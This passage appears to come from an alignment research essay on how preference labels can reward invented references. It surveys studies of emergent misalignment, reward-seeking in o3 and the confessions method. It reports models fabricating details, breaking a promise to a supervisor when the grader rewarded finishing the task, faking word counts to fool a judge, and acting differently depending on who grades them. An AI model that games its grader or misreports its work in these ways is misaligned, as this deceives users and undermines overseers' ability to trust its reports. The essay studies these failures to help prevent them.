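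In the insulin example, a real reference is worth +0.4 points and one the rater knows is invented is worth −1.6. Suppose the rater doesn't look anything up and trusts an ordinary-looking reference with probability p. The reference's apparent value is then 0.4p − 1.6(1 − p), whether or not the reference exists.

| Rater's trust in the reference | A (invented) relative to B | C (real) relative to B |
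|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Rater looks it up | −1.60 | +0.40 |

At 95% trust, the labels favor inventing a reference over leaving it out, and the rater overestimates A by 1.9 points. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the trained policy looks better to the rater than the best honest policy does, and the rater overestimates it more. Making raters generally suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because at 70% trust the labels discourage every reference, including C's real one.

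Suspicion can also lead to what the paper calls overjustification, in which a policy makes its work worse to prove that the work is good. A model facing distrustful raters might quote the 1922 report at length to show that it exists, even if the user wanted a short answer. The main theorem covers cases where the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. In these cases, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the situation fully determines what the rater sees. The argument also extends to DPO.

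Even when the developer knows exactly how much raters trust references, the labels can't separate the value of real references from that of invented ones. Suppose raters think a reference is 90% likely to be real, and the labels imply that references are worth 0.2 points on average. That fits the true values, where a real reference adds 0.4 points and an invented one subtracts 1.6, since 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.2. But it fits equally well if real references are worth nothing and invented ones are worth two points. A reward model that favored fabrication would therefore explain the labels perfectly, and collecting more labels from the same raters would not rule it out.

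The theorem describes ideal training with unlimited data, so it shows which way training pushes a model but not how strongly. Wen and colleagues observed this pressure in practice, when their evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The rater of answer A lacks the missing fact only because they don't have time to check. One remedy Lang and colleagues mention is to combine many cheap labels with some expensive ones from people who have all the relevant information, which in this case they could get by searching for the paper.

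### Whether small fabrications spread

More alarmingly, rewarding invented details might teach a model to deceive in general. The closest experiments are on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior elsewhere.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, one with obvious errors and one with subtle errors. The researchers then trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 unrelated prompts. A copy trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct advice showed no such effect.

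Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. This may be partly because copies trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which weren't counted as misaligned. The researchers also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned too. One score per answer was enough to cause this, so the result is closer to preference training than the imitation experiments are.

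Two other studies measured dishonesty directly. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models trained on severely wrong medical answers scored 34.46 on a measure of deception, while models trained on normal answers scored 22.16. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that replacing as little as 1% to 5% of clean training samples with bad ones caused substantial dishonesty, including on unrelated subjects.

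That percentage measures something different from the 2.7% of tokens that are false in answer A. A few answers in the experiment were bad as a whole, whereas answer A gives sound advice and only its source is false. None of these studies trained a model on good answers with one invented detail each, or on preference labels that favored such answers.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. GPT-4o had been through preference training and still invented details, such as a title for Kalai's dissertation when Kalai and colleagues asked for it. But the copies that Wang and colleagues trained on correct advice were not broadly misaligned, so a model can evidently have a habit of inventing details without broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how much of the data was wrong, and that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model trained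 on insecure code. Ordinary preference data contains many harmless examples.

However, their test looked for malicious or illegal suggestions, so it would have missed subtler bluffing. A model trained on invented references might also learn to claim that it ran a test or read a file when it hadn't. This danger seems more plausible, and testing for it would be fairly simple. A developer could train two copies of a model on pairs like A and B, with labels favoring A for one copy and B for the other, then compare how often each makes false claims about its own work.

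Higher deception scores also need careful interpretation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning shapes a model's behavior rather than its beliefs. A model trained on false statements may produce more of them automatically, without any strategy to mislead.

Training models to be honest about small things may also make them more honest about larger ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. If this holds up, the wider gain in honesty from correcting invented references could matter more than the accuracy of the references.

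### Learning what the grader rewards

Training could also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.

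Each copy then got a coding task that required a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. In coding tests where the grader and another authority differed only in the style they preferred, the model also sided with the grader more often on average as training progressed, though the trend was mixed on some tests.

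This evidence comes from one training run, on tasks unlike answering a question about insulin, and nobody has repeated it with invented references. If the same thing happened with references, a model would check them when it predicted that a fact-checker would grade its answer and invent them when it predicted that a hurried rater would. Its error rate in a test would then be lower than its error rate elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that a model seeking reward and a model with the intended goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Better labels would improve the behavior of both models but would not show which one the developer had trained.

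### Rewarding honesty separately

When training doesn't reward honesty, how honest a model becomes can depend on the random seed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle 20 times, changing only the seed. The model could already admit when its solution had failed, and the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. After training, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

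Training discourages honest admissions of failure partly because they appear in failed answers and share the blame. The same credit assignment problem gives an invented reference in a winning answer credit it didn't earn. In all 517 groups of answers where Feng and colleagues could check, the update worked against the admission. Shielding the admission from the penalty raised the rate of admissions by 19 points in a small pilot, but did not reliably make the runs more alike.

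Specifying when a behavior should occur did make it reliable. After training that left the use of a polite phrase open, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes training honesty through a second output, called a confession. After the model answers the user, a further instruction asks it to report what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

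OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, disobeying instructions and hallucination. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess in 22% of those; if it misbehaved in half, it failed to confess in about 9% of them. The average also combines different faults, so it doesn't show how often the model would confess to inventing a reference.

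A more persuasive result came from a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after them. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that true admissions are easy to verify because they show the judge where to look. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

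This reasoning works for answer A if the model suspects that its reference is invented. It can then write that it hasn't confirmed the paper exists, and a judge has little reason to doubt that. If the model suspects nothing, it will report that the reference is genuine. A judge without a search engine has no grounds for marking that down either, so training won't teach the model to find the error.

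OpenAI's results match this. Almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that confessions fail more often after genuine confusion than after deliberate misbehavior. The method is therefore better at catching dishonesty than honest mistakes. The probe results suggest that perhaps a third of invented details are honest mistakes, which only an outside check would find.

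Confessions also leave the original incentive in place. Raters still determine the answer's reward, so if they prefer A to B, the model will keep writing A and disclose its doubts only afterward, when asked for a report. A user who sees only the answer gains nothing. A developer could use the confessions to decide which references to look up, and then label those answers correctly. But if the resulting labels penalized answers because of what the model had confessed, training would discourage confessions. OpenAI's design avoids this by never letting a confession count against the answer, which also prevents the developer from using confessions to penalize the fabrications they reveal.
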